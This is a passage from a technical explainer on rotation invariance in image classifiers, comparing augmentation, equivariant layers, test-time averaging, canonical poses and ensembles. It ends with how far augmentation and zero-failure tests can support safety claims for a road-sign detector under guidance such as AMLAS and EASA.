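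Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran controlled experiments of this general kind, varying the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations in training. Generalization to missing combinations depended on variety rather than on the number of images alone. When training covered more combinations, the networks developed features that are sums of separate parts:

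$$f(\text{class } i, \text{pose } j) = a_i + b_j$$

For example, suppose an upright 4 has the features (3, 1), a sideways 4 has (3, 5) and an upright 7 has (8, 1). Turning the 4 adds (0, 4), so a sideways 7 should have (8, 5). A final layer that uses only the first feature can then identify both digits in either pose. With 50 classes and 12 poses, there are 600 combinations, but the features of 61 suitably chosen ones would determine those of all the others.

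Uselis and colleagues proved that this structure allows perfect generalization from few combinations. A network with fixed similarity scores, as in the kernel theory, could not develop this structure during training. Their result also means that coverage and rule learning partly overlap as explanations, because sufficiently varied coverage can lead a network to learn the rule. When they tested the pretrained models DINO and CLIP, both performed better than chance on combinations but imperfectly, which suggests that these models only partly have the structure.

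*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) extends the method to more than 5,000 trained vision models, again testing new combinations of known concepts, and describes general-purpose architectures as limited at this task. The models were trained on controlled data, not on a web-scale collection with chosen combinations removed. Removing them would require finding, for example, every upside-down forklift among hundreds of millions of photographs, and a large model would then have to be trained on the rest.

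The evidence on web-scale models is therefore mostly indirect. One clue is whether their performance depends on the angle. In *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025), Gemini nearly matched people on geometry problems in a 90-degree condition but did worse at other angles and very badly when the examples had random orientations. These changes did not significantly affect people. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) found that large vision models, including CLIP and DINOv3, also had more difficulty as rotations became more complex. But people take longer over such rotations too, so increasing difficulty does not by itself rule out a general method.

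Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to a direct test, because their models had already trained on large datasets. They found that variation in some classes helps only very similar classes. The pretraining data are unknown, so the models might already have trained on the missing combinations. That would make a success hard to interpret, but it can't explain a failure. Fine-tuning might explain the failure, because it increased the average loss from changes of pose and so could have damaged a more general ability that the pretrained models had.

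## Which methods give an invariance that extends further, and at what cost?

A developer can guarantee invariance on every input, including images unlike the training data, by sharing weights across transformations, averaging the output over transformed copies of the input, or turning every input to a standard pose. For images, the guarantee is exact only for transformations that a computer can apply exactly, such as quarter turns. Averaging the outputs of many networks, each trained separately with augmentation, also works on unfamiliar images, but exact invariance would take infinitely many networks. An invariance penalty or generated training images can't guarantee invariance on a new image, because their effect there still depends on what the network learned from other images.

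### Sharing weights across transformations

Built-in invariance comes from using the same weights for every version of an input. An ordinary convolutional layer applies one filter at every position. A layer designed for quarter turns also applies the filter in four orientations. Suppose the filter's strongest responses to an image of the digit 4 are 5, 1, 0 and 2, one for each orientation. Turning the image by 90 degrees shifts these to 2, 5, 1 and 0. The maximum is still 5 and the average is still 2, so a final layer that receives only the maximum or the average gives the same output. This holds for any weights and any image, even before training.

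King and colleagues describe the usual design, which has several equivariant layers and takes the maximum or average only at the end. Discarding orientation too early often lowers accuracy. For example, a 4 and a 7 differ partly in the angles between their strokes, and a layer that discards each stroke's orientation loses those angles. Weight sharing can also reduce the training data needed, because a network with built-in rotation invariance has to learn only one edge-detecting filter, while an augmented network has to learn one for each of many orientations.

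Subsampling can break the guarantee for rotations, as it did for shifts, and removing it takes a lot of computation. If a layer keeps positions 1, 3 and 5 in a row of six, rotating the image by 180 degrees moves the content of position 1 to position 6, which the layer skips. At angles such as 22.5 degrees, interpolation (estimating the new pixels from their neighbours) and cropped corners also break the guarantee. For changes of size, the scale-channel networks could cover only as many sizes as they had rescaled copies of the image.

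The developer also has to choose the transformations in advance and usually needs a specialised network, since most standard designs lack the required symmetry. Memory and computation typically grow with the number of orientations.

### Averaging the output over transformed copies

Test-time averaging adds the same kind of guarantee to a finished network. The program transforms the input in every way the group allows, runs the network on each copy, and averages the outputs:

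$$f_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(gx)$$

Rotating the input by 90 degrees only changes the order of the four rotated copies, so the average of the network's outputs stays the same. The network needs no retraining and can have any architecture. Subsampling inside the network doesn't break this invariance, because the network receives the same four images each time.

Averaging over a group of transformations requires running the network once per transformation, which is four times for quarter turns and 360 times for rotations by whole degrees. If the group is infinite, the network can only average over a sample, so the result is approximate. Interpolation and lost corners also cause small differences between the copies of an image and the copies of its rotated version.

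Averaging makes the output invariant but can make it wrong. Suppose a network trained only on upright digits gives a 4 the correct label with probability 0.9 when it is upright, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other three orientations. The average is 0.4 at every orientation, so the network may misclassify even the upright digit. Augmentation helps by making each output in the average more accurate.

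Averaging over a limited range does not guarantee exact invariance either. For an upright 4, rotations from -30 to +30 degrees produce tilts over the same range, but for a 4 that leans by 30 degrees, they produce tilts from 0 to 60 degrees. Half of those tilts are outside the augmented range, where the network's predictions may be poor.

### Turning every input to a standard pose

A program can avoid running the network on many versions of each input by choosing one. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, did this using the directions in which an image gets brighter. Their program averages these directions along two circles around the centre and rotates the image until the average points upwards. If the original image is turned by 40 degrees, the average direction turns with it, and the program rotates the image back by an extra 40 degrees. An image turned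 by any angle therefore reaches the network in the same orientation.

This guarantee is exact for an ideal image without pixels or borders, as long as the average direction is well defined. If brightness increases equally in all directions, the average is zero and the program needs another rule. If the average is close to zero, a tiny interpolation error can greatly change the chosen pose.

The researchers tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs rotated through the full circle in one-degree steps:

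| Training | Standard pose? | Accuracy, unrotated | Average over all angles | Worst angle for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Random rotations | No | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Worst of ten rotations | No | 69.3% | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
| Random rotations | Yes | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

With exact invariance, the three accuracies in each row would be equal. The standard pose brought them much closer together, but a gap of 14 points remained even with augmentation. Much of that gap came from interpolating pixels when the images were rotated. For the network with ordinary training and the standard pose, worst-angle accuracy was 74.5% with the smoothest interpolation method and 34.6% when each new pixel copied its nearest neighbour. Gandikota and colleagues point out that interpolation errors are more common in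 artificial tests than in photographs of objects that have really turned, because a camera converts the scene into pixels only once.

Using the standard pose takes little extra computation, unlike training on the worst of ten rotations. But it lowered accuracy on unrotated photographs from 94.0% to 88.0%, probably because it removed the information that cars and horses are usually upright. The loss was almost zero on photographs of skin lesions, which have no natural upright direction. Adding the standard pose to a network trained on random rotations raised worst-angle accuracy on those photographs from 82.3% to 88.6%.

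The guarantee can be exact for three-dimensional objects stored as lists of points, because rotating or rescaling the points doesn't involve pixels. Gandikota and colleagues tested PointNet, a classifier for such objects, at nine sizes from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. After training with sizes from 0.8 to 1.25 times the original, it was 86.0% accurate at the original size but misclassified every object at one or more of the nine sizes. Augmenting over the whole range of sizes lowered accuracy at the original size to 30.7%. When the program instead rescaled every object to the same average distance between its points and its centre, accuracy was 86.1% at all nine sizes.

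This handles sizes beyond the augmented range, which augmentation could not do. It is harder with a photograph, because the program would first have to find the object and could not restore detail the camera never recorded.

### Averaging many augmented networks

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel proved that when the training data is augmented with every transformation in a finite group, the average of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly invariant. This holds for every input and throughout training, even though the individual networks are not invariant.

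Their proof uses the kernel from the theory of missing poses, which gives a similarity score $k(x,x')$ for two images. For a fully connected network, it has three steps:

1. Rotating both images by the same amount does not change their similarity, so $k(gx,gx') = k(x,x')$. The random starting weights favour no pixel over another, so moving the pixels of both images in the same way makes no difference on average.
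2. Full augmentation puts every rotated copy of every training image into the training set. Rotating the whole set therefore only changes the order of its images. By the first step, rotating a new image has the same effect on its list of similarities as reordering the training set.
3. With a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, the ensemble's output after training time $t$ is

$$\bar f_t(x) = k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta K t}\big)\,Y$$

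Here $k(x,X)$ lists the similarities of $x$ to the training images $X$, $K$ contains the similarities between the training images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $Y$ lists the labels. Rotating $x$ reorders $k(x,X)$. Because of the first two steps, this has the same effect as reordering the labels. All copies of a training image have the same label, so the reordering doesn't change the labels or, therefore, the output.

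Suppose a shoe has similarities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 to the four orientations of a 4 in the training set. A quarter turn of the shoe changes them to 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula gives all four copies of the 4 the same weight, and the similarities add up to 1.0 either way, so the 4 contributes the same amount to the output. The same is true of every other training image, so turning the shoe doesn't change the output, whether or not it resembles a digit.

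The theorem does not imply that the output is useful. At $t = 0$, for example, the formula gives zero for every image, which is perfectly invariant.

Gerken and Kessel first tested the result on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that are each +1 or -1. The grid's energy depends on which neighbouring spins agree, so a quarter turn does not change it. They trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid, in ensembles of 100 to 10,000 members. To create unfamiliar inputs, they replaced the spins with random numbers, most of them far larger than 1. Individual networks' predictions varied across the four orientations by about 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

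They then trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST clothing images with 4, 8 or 16 evenly spaced rotations and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many versions of each digit, on average, received the same label as the unrotated one. The methods compared used networks with roughly the same number of parameters.

| Method | Out of 4 | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
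| Augmentation without ensembling | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Average of 100 augmented networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Standard pose | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

With 16 rotations, the ensemble gave 95% of each orbit the same label, compared with 80% without ensembling. Built-in equivariance and the standard pose gave perfect invariance for quarter turns, but interpolation broke their guarantees at the other angles. With 16 rotations, the ensemble was about as invariant as the network with built-in equivariance, and the standard pose did slightly worse than augmentation alone. A guarantee that holds for ideal images can therefore help little on images 28 pixels wide.

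On microscope images of bowel tissue, even an ensemble of five networks was more invariant on unfamiliar inputs than its members were.

### How far a real ensemble is from the ideal one

A real ensemble has a limited number of members. For very wide networks, Gerken and Kessel calculate how many members $M$ are enough to bring the average within $\delta$ of the infinite ensemble's output with probability $1-\epsilon$:

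$$M > -\frac{2\Sigma}{\delta^2}\ln\big(\sqrt{\pi}\,\epsilon\big)$$

$\Sigma$ is the variance of the individual networks' outputs for a given image. If it is 0.01, then 33 networks are enough to come within 0.05 with 99% probability, and 130 are enough for 0.025. Networks often disagree more on unfamiliar images, so reaching the same precision on them takes more networks.

Continuous groups add another error, because a training set cannot contain every angle. If the trained rotations form a finite group, such as 16 evenly spaced turns, the infinite ensemble satisfies

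$$|\bar f_t(x) - \bar f_t(gx)| \le \epsilon_A\, C(x)$$

for every rotation $g$. The number $\epsilon_A$ measures how far a rotation can be from the nearest trained one, and $C(x)$ depends on the image but not on the rotation. The bound shrinks as the trained rotations get closer together. After training with 16 rotations, more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations left the ensemble's predicted label unchanged.

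The bound's derivation assumes infinite width and a fixed training set. Ordinary random augmentation draws new angles in every pass through the data, so the bound does not cover it.

### Networks of ordinary width

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed both restrictions. Their proof covers networks of any width, training in small random batches, and random augmentation over any compact group, including all rotations. It still applies only to the exact average over all possible starting weights and training runs.

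In this argument, each network has equally likely twins. In the earlier example with two pixels, the network with weights 5 and 1 gave 16 before the swap and 8 after it. A twin with weights 1 and 5 gives 8 before and 16 after. Neither network is invariant, but their average is 12 both before and after the swap. If the starting weights are random in a symmetric way, both networks are equally likely at the start, and they remain so throughout training because full augmentation treats them alike.

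The proof has two main conditions. The starting weights must have a symmetric distribution, which the usual bell curve can provide. The architecture must also allow the twin of every network it allows. For quarter turns, a convolutional network meets this second condition if its filters are square, because a turned square filter is still square, but not if their shape is asymmetric.

Nordenfors and Flinth tested these conditions with ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, trained on digits with random quarter turns. The table shows how many of an image's four orientations received the same label as the unrotated one:

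| Filter shape | Starting weights | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric | Symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric | Asymmetric | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The ensemble that met both conditions was the most invariant, and the differences between ensembles were larger on the unfamiliar photographs. It still fell short of 4, probably because 1,000 networks only approximate the exact average. The other two ensembles did better than the theory could explain. Training also seemed to make the asymmetric ensembles more invariant, but the theorem shows only that training preserves a symmetry present in the starting weights.

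The theorem covers continuous rotations in principle, but it requires transformations that combine and reverse exactly. Rotating a pixel image by 10 degrees fails this requirement because it blurs the image. The theorem also excludes changes of size and ordinary shifts, because their groups are not compact. Averaging networks therefore gives no guarantee for sizes beyond the augmented range.

### Why averaging does not fix a missing pose

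The failures on missing poses and untransformed classes don't contradict these theorems, because the theorems concern full augmentation. Full augmentation shows the model every training image of every class in every transformation, so only the image itself is new at test time.

Suppose the training set in the shoe example lacks the first of the four copies of the 4. The shoe's similarities to the other three copies add up to 0.5 before the quarter turn and 0.8 after it. Those three copies may also no longer have equal weights, so the output is no longer guaranteed to stay constant. The same happens if the network trains on tilted 4s but only upright 7s, or on tilts that stop at 30 degrees.

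A larger ensemble would not help, because Perin and Deny's kernel predictions already describe the average of infinitely many very wide networks. In their theory, that average can still mislabel a missing pose.

The theorems also allow for a single network, trained on augmented digits, to lose its invariance on images of clothing. Lyle and colleagues found that the response to clothing differed greatly between random seeds. Averaging across networks cancels these differences when they have no preferred direction, which full augmentation and symmetric starting weights ensure.

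### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 training runs and 100 network runs per prediction. For quarter turns, test-time averaging gives exact invariance with one trained network and four runs per prediction. An ensemble therefore makes most sense for a developer who already wants one for another reason, such as estimating how uncertain a prediction is.

Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, tested a substitute that needs only one training run. They trained a network until it converged, continued training for more passes through the data, and averaged the weights saved after each of these extra passes. The result is a single network, so predictions take no more compute than before averaging.

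Weight averaging increased the share of each orbit that received the orbit's most common label. This share rose in every image test, across several architectures, by up to 8.14 percentage points on CIFAR-100, and it rose even in one case where accuracy fell slightly. However, these gains were measured on ordinary test images, and the resulting networks are still not exactly invariant. The theory behind the method predicts an improvement in symmetry but does not guarantee invariance on every input.

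Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, also need only one training run. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that, under conditions similar to those of Nordenfors and Flinth, full augmentation keeps this distribution symmetric if it starts out symmetric. The average prediction is then exactly equivariant. In practice, the program approximates this average with $T$ networks drawn from the distribution, and the bound on the resulting error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The program must run all $T$ networks for every prediction.

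### When augmentation matches built-in invariance

Augmentation can make a deep linear network exactly invariant without any averaging. Such a network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so it amounts to multiplying the input by one matrix. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* compares training such a network with full augmentation to restricting it to invariant matrices from the start. With a squared-error loss, both approaches have the same best solution and the same critical points, which are the solutions where the loss has zero slope. Only the best solution is a minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one.

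If a matrix is invariant, it is invariant on every input, so this learned invariance extends to clothing as well as digits. The proof assumes that the training images vary in every direction, so the data determine every weight. It also assumes that the transformations preserve the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values, as quarter turns do.

The researchers checked the result on 1,000 small images of digits. Quarter turns move a pixel through four positions, so an invariant matrix must have the same weights for all four. With augmentation, these weights became nearly equal. Augmentation used four times as many training images as the restricted network and about four times as many parameters, so it required considerably more computation. The researchers caution that augmentation and the restricted network generally give different solutions for more complex networks or other losses.

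For nonlinear networks, Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested whether the remaining gap comes from training or from how the network makes its predictions. The task was to classify points in a ring divided into alternating sectors, a pattern that stays the same under $n$ rotations. The network with built-in invariance averaged its output over all $n$ rotated copies of a point. The augmented network also received all the copies in training, but only one copy in the test. In a third version, the augmented network averaged its output over the copies in the test too. The table shows how many training examples each version needed to reach 80% accuracy:

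| Rotations, $n$ | Built-in invariance | Augmentation, one copy in test | Augmentation, average in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | Not reached | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | Not reached | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | Not reached | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | Not reached | 1,600 |

The first and last columns match because the two versions perform the same computation. Their accuracy was identical after every pass through the data. This would not be true of networks with equivariant layers throughout, whose internal features also have the symmetry.

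The middle column makes augmentation look worse than it usually is. Adly's training program averaged the outputs for the copies before computing the loss, while ordinary augmentation computes a loss for each copy. Suppose a positive output means the correct class and the four copies get 9, -1, -1 and -3. The average is 1, which is correct, although three of the four copies are misclassified. Training on the average therefore does little to make the network classify each copy correctly. The experiment shows that a network trained on averaged outputs should also be tested on them, but not that ordinary augmentation would fail on this task.

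A network with built-in invariance took $n$ times as much computation per example as one without it, but needed only roughly $1/n$ as many examples, so the total computation for training was similar. Each prediction still took more computation.

Larger comparisons give conflicting results on whether built-in symmetry is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues cite one in which large augmented networks matched equivariant ones at classifying spherical images, and another in which equivariant models did better at every computing budget tested.

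### The cost of choosing the wrong symmetry

Guaranteeing invariance on every input does harm if the task lacks the symmetry. Adly also built a network that averaged over the wrong rotations, for example in steps of 63 degrees instead of 90. As $n$ grew, the amount of data this network needed rose much faster than for the network with the correct rotations. It seemed to do worse even than a network with no built-in symmetry, but that comparison was too uncertain to be conclusive.

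Digits pose the same problem because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. King and colleagues designed an architecture for such tasks that takes the maximum response over a small range of transformations instead of the whole group. Its features change little when the input turns slightly but can still change when it turns a lot. They prove limits on how much an individual feature can change, but not on how much the final label can. In tests on artificial data with few training examples, the architecture did better than convolutional networks trained with augmentation.

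## Does training with augmentation show that a safety requirement is met?

Training with augmentation does not show that a network meets a safety requirement, even if the augmented range covers every transformation in the requirement. The requirement concerns the network's answers on new images, and a record of the images used in training does not establish that those answers will be correct. To support a claim about them, a developer has to test the trained network or prove properties of it.

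Developers of a car's detector for 20 classes of road sign might require that tilting a sign by up to 20 degrees never changes the detector's answer, because posts lean and cars roll on uneven roads. The requirement applies to every class and in all specified conditions. These conditions, called the operational domain, might include daylight, dusk and rain but exclude snow.

### One requirement, clause by clause

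The requirement covers every class $c$, every condition $d$ in the operational domain, every image $x$ of an upright sign of class $c$ in condition $d$, and every angle $\varphi$ from -20 to +20 degrees. For all of these,

$$F(g_\varphi x) = F(x)$$

where $F(x)$ is the class that the detector reports and $g_\varphi$ tilts the sign by $\varphi$. A detector that answers "stop" to every sign would satisfy this, so the developers also need $F(x) = c$. Together, the two conditions mean that every tilted sign gets the right label.

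Augmentation helps with each clause but completes none of them:

| Clause | What augmentation supplies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | Tilted copies of the training photographs | The detector may misread tilted signs in new photographs |
| Every class | Tilted copies of the classes the developer rotates | A class shown only upright inherits little invariance to rotation |
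| All specified conditions | Tilted copies in the conditions that the photographs show | The photographs may include rain and dusk but not rain at dusk |
| Any tilt up to 20 degrees | Random tilts from the range | The detector may fail in narrow bands of angles |
| The same, correct answer | A lower average loss over the copies | A low average can hide failures on a few copies |

The word "tilt" also needs a definition. Augmentation software rotates the whole photograph, which imitates the view from a car leaning to one side fairly well. When a signpost leans, the sign turns but the background stays upright. The best network in Abbas and Deny's tests handled rotated pictures better than rotated objects on an upright background, so success on rotated photographs doesn't show that a network can handle leaning signs.

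The range of tilts in training also depends on the sign's angle in the original photograph. If the sign leans 5 degrees to the right, rotating the photograph by up to 20 degrees either way produces tilts from 15 degrees left to 25 degrees right. To cover the full 20 degrees on both sides, the developer has to record the original tilt or rotate over a wider range.

### Training records and test results

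Suppose the developers' records state that they rotated images from all 20 classes by random angles from -20 to +20 degrees for 100 passes through the data. The records would be just as accurate if the network were too small for the task, or if training had stopped before it learned much. They describe the training procedure, and the same procedure can produce networks that behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found with 50 copies of ResNet-50.

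A record of training with augmentation is not enough to show that a safety requirement is met. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was trained across the whole augmentation range for every class, but it still failed on many images somewhere in that range.

A mathematical theorem can sometimes show how a model will behave from how it was trained. But the theorems on ensembles do not settle whether the safety requirement is met here, because any real ensemble is finite. The guarantee from built-in invariance does not settle it either, because a computer cannot rotate a pixel image by 20 degrees without some error.

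Training records are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the developers rotated images from only 12 of the 20 classes, a reviewer can see from the record, before anyone runs a test, that the other eight need attention. If the record shows that they rotated images from all 20, that removes this doubt, but the detector could still fail for other reasons.

### Where safety guidance places augmentation

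*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process developed at the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It gives a medical example similar to the sign requirement, in which a classifier that looks for cancer in chest X-rays must tolerate rotations of up to 15 degrees. The developers can rotate each image in one-degree steps and give the copies the original label.

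AMLAS treats augmentation as part of generating data, along with collection and preprocessing. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements. The developer has to show only that the data make it possible to train a model that satisfies them.

Evidence about behaviour comes from the later verification stage. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, which can be a test or a formal proof, and verification must be sufficiently independent of development. The developers must not see the verification images, because they could then train a model to avoid the particular failures in those images without fixing the general weakness that causes them.

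The testers should also try to make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts stopping distances and behaves safely at all but three of the evenly spaced test values. The testers may then need more data around those three values to find where the unsafe regions begin and end. A sign detector that failed at 17 degrees would likewise need extra tests between 16 and 18 degrees.

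In a later paper from the same group, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) show that augmentation can also help with verification. In their example, the developers of a stop-sign detector find too few images of heavy rain in their data and add synthetic ones. The verification team later needs images of difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Where real photographs of these are unavailable, the team alters existing images.

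In the second case, the altered images are used to test the detector. Its performance on them is evidence only to the extent that they are realistic. For MRI scans altered to imitate different patient positions, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a clinician check a random sample to make sure the images look credible.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, classifies augmentation in much the same way in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper lists image rotation, flipping and cropping under data collection, as ways to fill gaps in a dataset. Separate objectives cover the trained model's behaviour:

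- The test images must be separate from those used in development and should ideally be real, with synthetic ones added where appropriate.
- Tests must cover every requirement that applies to the trained model.
- The developer must check that the model is stable throughout the operational domain, including at its edges.
- Robustness tests must include adverse conditions, out-of-distribution inputs and inputs chosen to make the model fail.

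EASA also expects a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model can do in operation than in development. One classical bound says that, with probability $1-\delta$, the error rate rises by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of independent training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the patterns are that this type of model can fit. With $d$ at one million, ten million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.55. An error rate of 1% in training could then be as high as 56% in operation, which is useless as a guarantee. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

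Augmentation doesn't solve this problem. Rotating 10,000 photographs to 41 angles each produces 410,000 images, but $n$ is still 10,000 because the copies of a photograph are not independent. EASA mentions the alternative of calculating a bound from test results. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity, but it needs a large test set.

ISO/PAS 8800, a related specification on AI safety in road vehicles, considers how to verify and validate machine-learning components, according to Paterson and colleagues. UL 4600, an American standard, calls for a safety case for a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car.

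Aviation rules on AI are still developing. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI rules, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

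ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risk factors and available methods for safety-related systems in general. ISO and IEC are also preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on April 11, 2026.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure can support

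Suppose the testers show the finished detector 3,000 tilted signs and it labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of a test with no failures is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this probability is 0.0497. A detector that fails on one sign in a thousand would pass such a test only about 5% of the time, and a worse one would pass less often. So the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is approximately $3/n$.

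The limit rises quickly when the claim is about each part of the test instead of the whole:

| Claim about | Trials for each | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| All signs together | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Each of the 20 classes | 150 | 2.0% |
| Each class in each of five conditions | 30 | 9.5% |
| A combination with a single trial | 1 | 95% |
| A combination with no trials | 0 | No limit |

The 2% limit holds for all 20 classes at once. If even one class had a failure rate of 2% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in the whole test would be at most 5%, whatever the failure rates of the other classes.

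Pooling the classes can hide a high failure rate in one of them. Suppose the detector fails on 1% of tilted "no entry" signs and never on the other 19 classes. With equal numbers of each class, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, so the claim of less than 0.1% is true. But tilted "no entry" signs fail at ten times that limit, and the test would have a 22% chance of finding no failures.

To support a limit of 0.1% for every class, the testers would need 2,995 trials per class, or 59,900 in total. Adding conditions makes complete coverage impractical. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 sign classes, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Supporting a 0.1% limit for each combination would take about 50 million trials, not including tests at different tilts.

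Adding more trials does not make a test cover a condition that the testers left out. Suppose they took no photographs at dusk, 3% of the car's driving is at dusk, and the detector fails on every sign then. The detector's failure rate on the road would be at least 3%, even though the test correctly supported an upper limit of 0.1% for the conditions it sampled.

### What counts as one trial

The calculation requires independent trials. If the testers photograph 100 signs and turn each to 30 angles, they have 3,000 images but only 100 independent signs. A test with no failures would support the claim that fewer than 3% of signs fail at one or more of those 30 angles. Consecutive video frames of the same sign are not independent either, because they share its tilt, dirt and background.

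Testing each sign at one random tilt can miss failures in narrow bands of angles. Suppose 3% of signs each have a one-degree band in which the detector fails. Those signs violate the requirement, which covers any tilt, but the failure rate on random tilts from the 40-degree range is only 0.075%. The test would find no failures about 10% of the time, and even an accurate estimate of this rate would make the detector seem reliable.

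The testers can fix this by counting a set of tilts as one trial. They could turn each sign from -20 to +20 degrees in half-degree steps, which gives 81 tilts, and count the trial as a failure if the detector gets any of them wrong. For 3,000 signs, this takes 243,000 runs of the network, which is little effort compared with taking the photographs. A half-degree grid would find every one-degree band of failures but could miss narrower ones. Geometric certification can rule those out, but so far it works mainly for small networks and small images.

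The 95% confidence also depends on using the test only once. Suppose the developers train 20 candidate networks, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and test each on an independent set of 3,000 signs. Each network has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developers then report only the successful test, the claim of 95% confidence is false.

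Developers might find a failure at 17 degrees, add more training images near that angle and repeat the same test. The new network may pass because it has learned to handle the particular signs in that test. EASA warns that changing the data or training settings after a test may invalidate the test set, and the developers may need a new one.

Testers can also plan for a few failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. To allow one failure and still support a limit of 0.1%, they need about 4,750 trials. They have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good also makes the confidence level wrong.

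### The strongest case for relying on augmentation

A developer could object that a "for every" requirement is unreasonable because no test can establish that it is met. The developer could instead aim for a low failure rate, augment every class over somewhat more than the required range in all the specified conditions, and let an independent team test the result. Paterson and colleagues also use a statistical requirement that the detector recognise stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.

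This is a good way to develop a detector, and the resulting safety claim can be sound, but the evidence for the claim comes from the tests. Augmentation makes the detector much more likely to pass them. The formula for a test with no failures contains only the failure rate and the number of trials, so a detector trained without augmentation would get the same limit on its failure rate if it passed the same test.

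Training evidence can still strengthen the case when tests are few. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sign class either never fails or fails 1% of the time. Past projects show that 90% of classes never failed after augmentation, compared with 50% without it. A class that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 150 trials. After a clean result, the probability that the class never fails is

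$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1\times 0.22} = 0.98$$

with augmentation, and 0.82 without it. After 3,000 trials per class, both probabilities would be almost exactly 1. The training evidence therefore matters most for classes and conditions with few tests. But the figures of 90% and 50% would themselves have to come from tests of similar detectors, and developers rarely have such a record.

EASA gives another reason to keep training evidence in the safety case. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it says a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. Knowing how the developers produced the images and labels helps a reviewer find mistakes that a test might share. For example, if the developers and testers use the same faulty program to rotate signs, the detector can pass every test and still fail on real leaning signs.

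A statistical requirement also needs careful wording. A detector with 95% accuracy averaged over all frames could miss a random 5% of the frames of every sign. The chance of missing ten frames in a row would then be about one in ten trillion. The detector could also miss every frame of 5% of signs, so the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. This second pattern is plausible for tilt, because a leaning sign leans by about the same amount in every frame. Requiring 95% accuracy for each sign separately would rule out the second pattern.

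Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less for safety than misreading it as 70 mph. The developers can therefore set a lower maximum error rate for the dangerous errors and test the corresponding signs more heavily. For example, if the system made no errors in 2,995 trials for stop signs and 150 for each of the other 19 classes (5,845 in total), this would support a maximum error rate of 0.1% for stop signs and 2% for each of the other classes.

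### A claim that the tests can carry

Suppose the testers photograph 3,000 different upright signs, 150 from each class, in the specified conditions. They turn each image to the 81 tilts, and the detector makes no errors. The developers can then make this claim:

> With 95% confidence, the installed version of the detector misclassifies fewer than 2% of the signs in each class at one or more of the 81 tested tilts. This applies when the whole image is rotated and the mix of signs and conditions is like that in the test.

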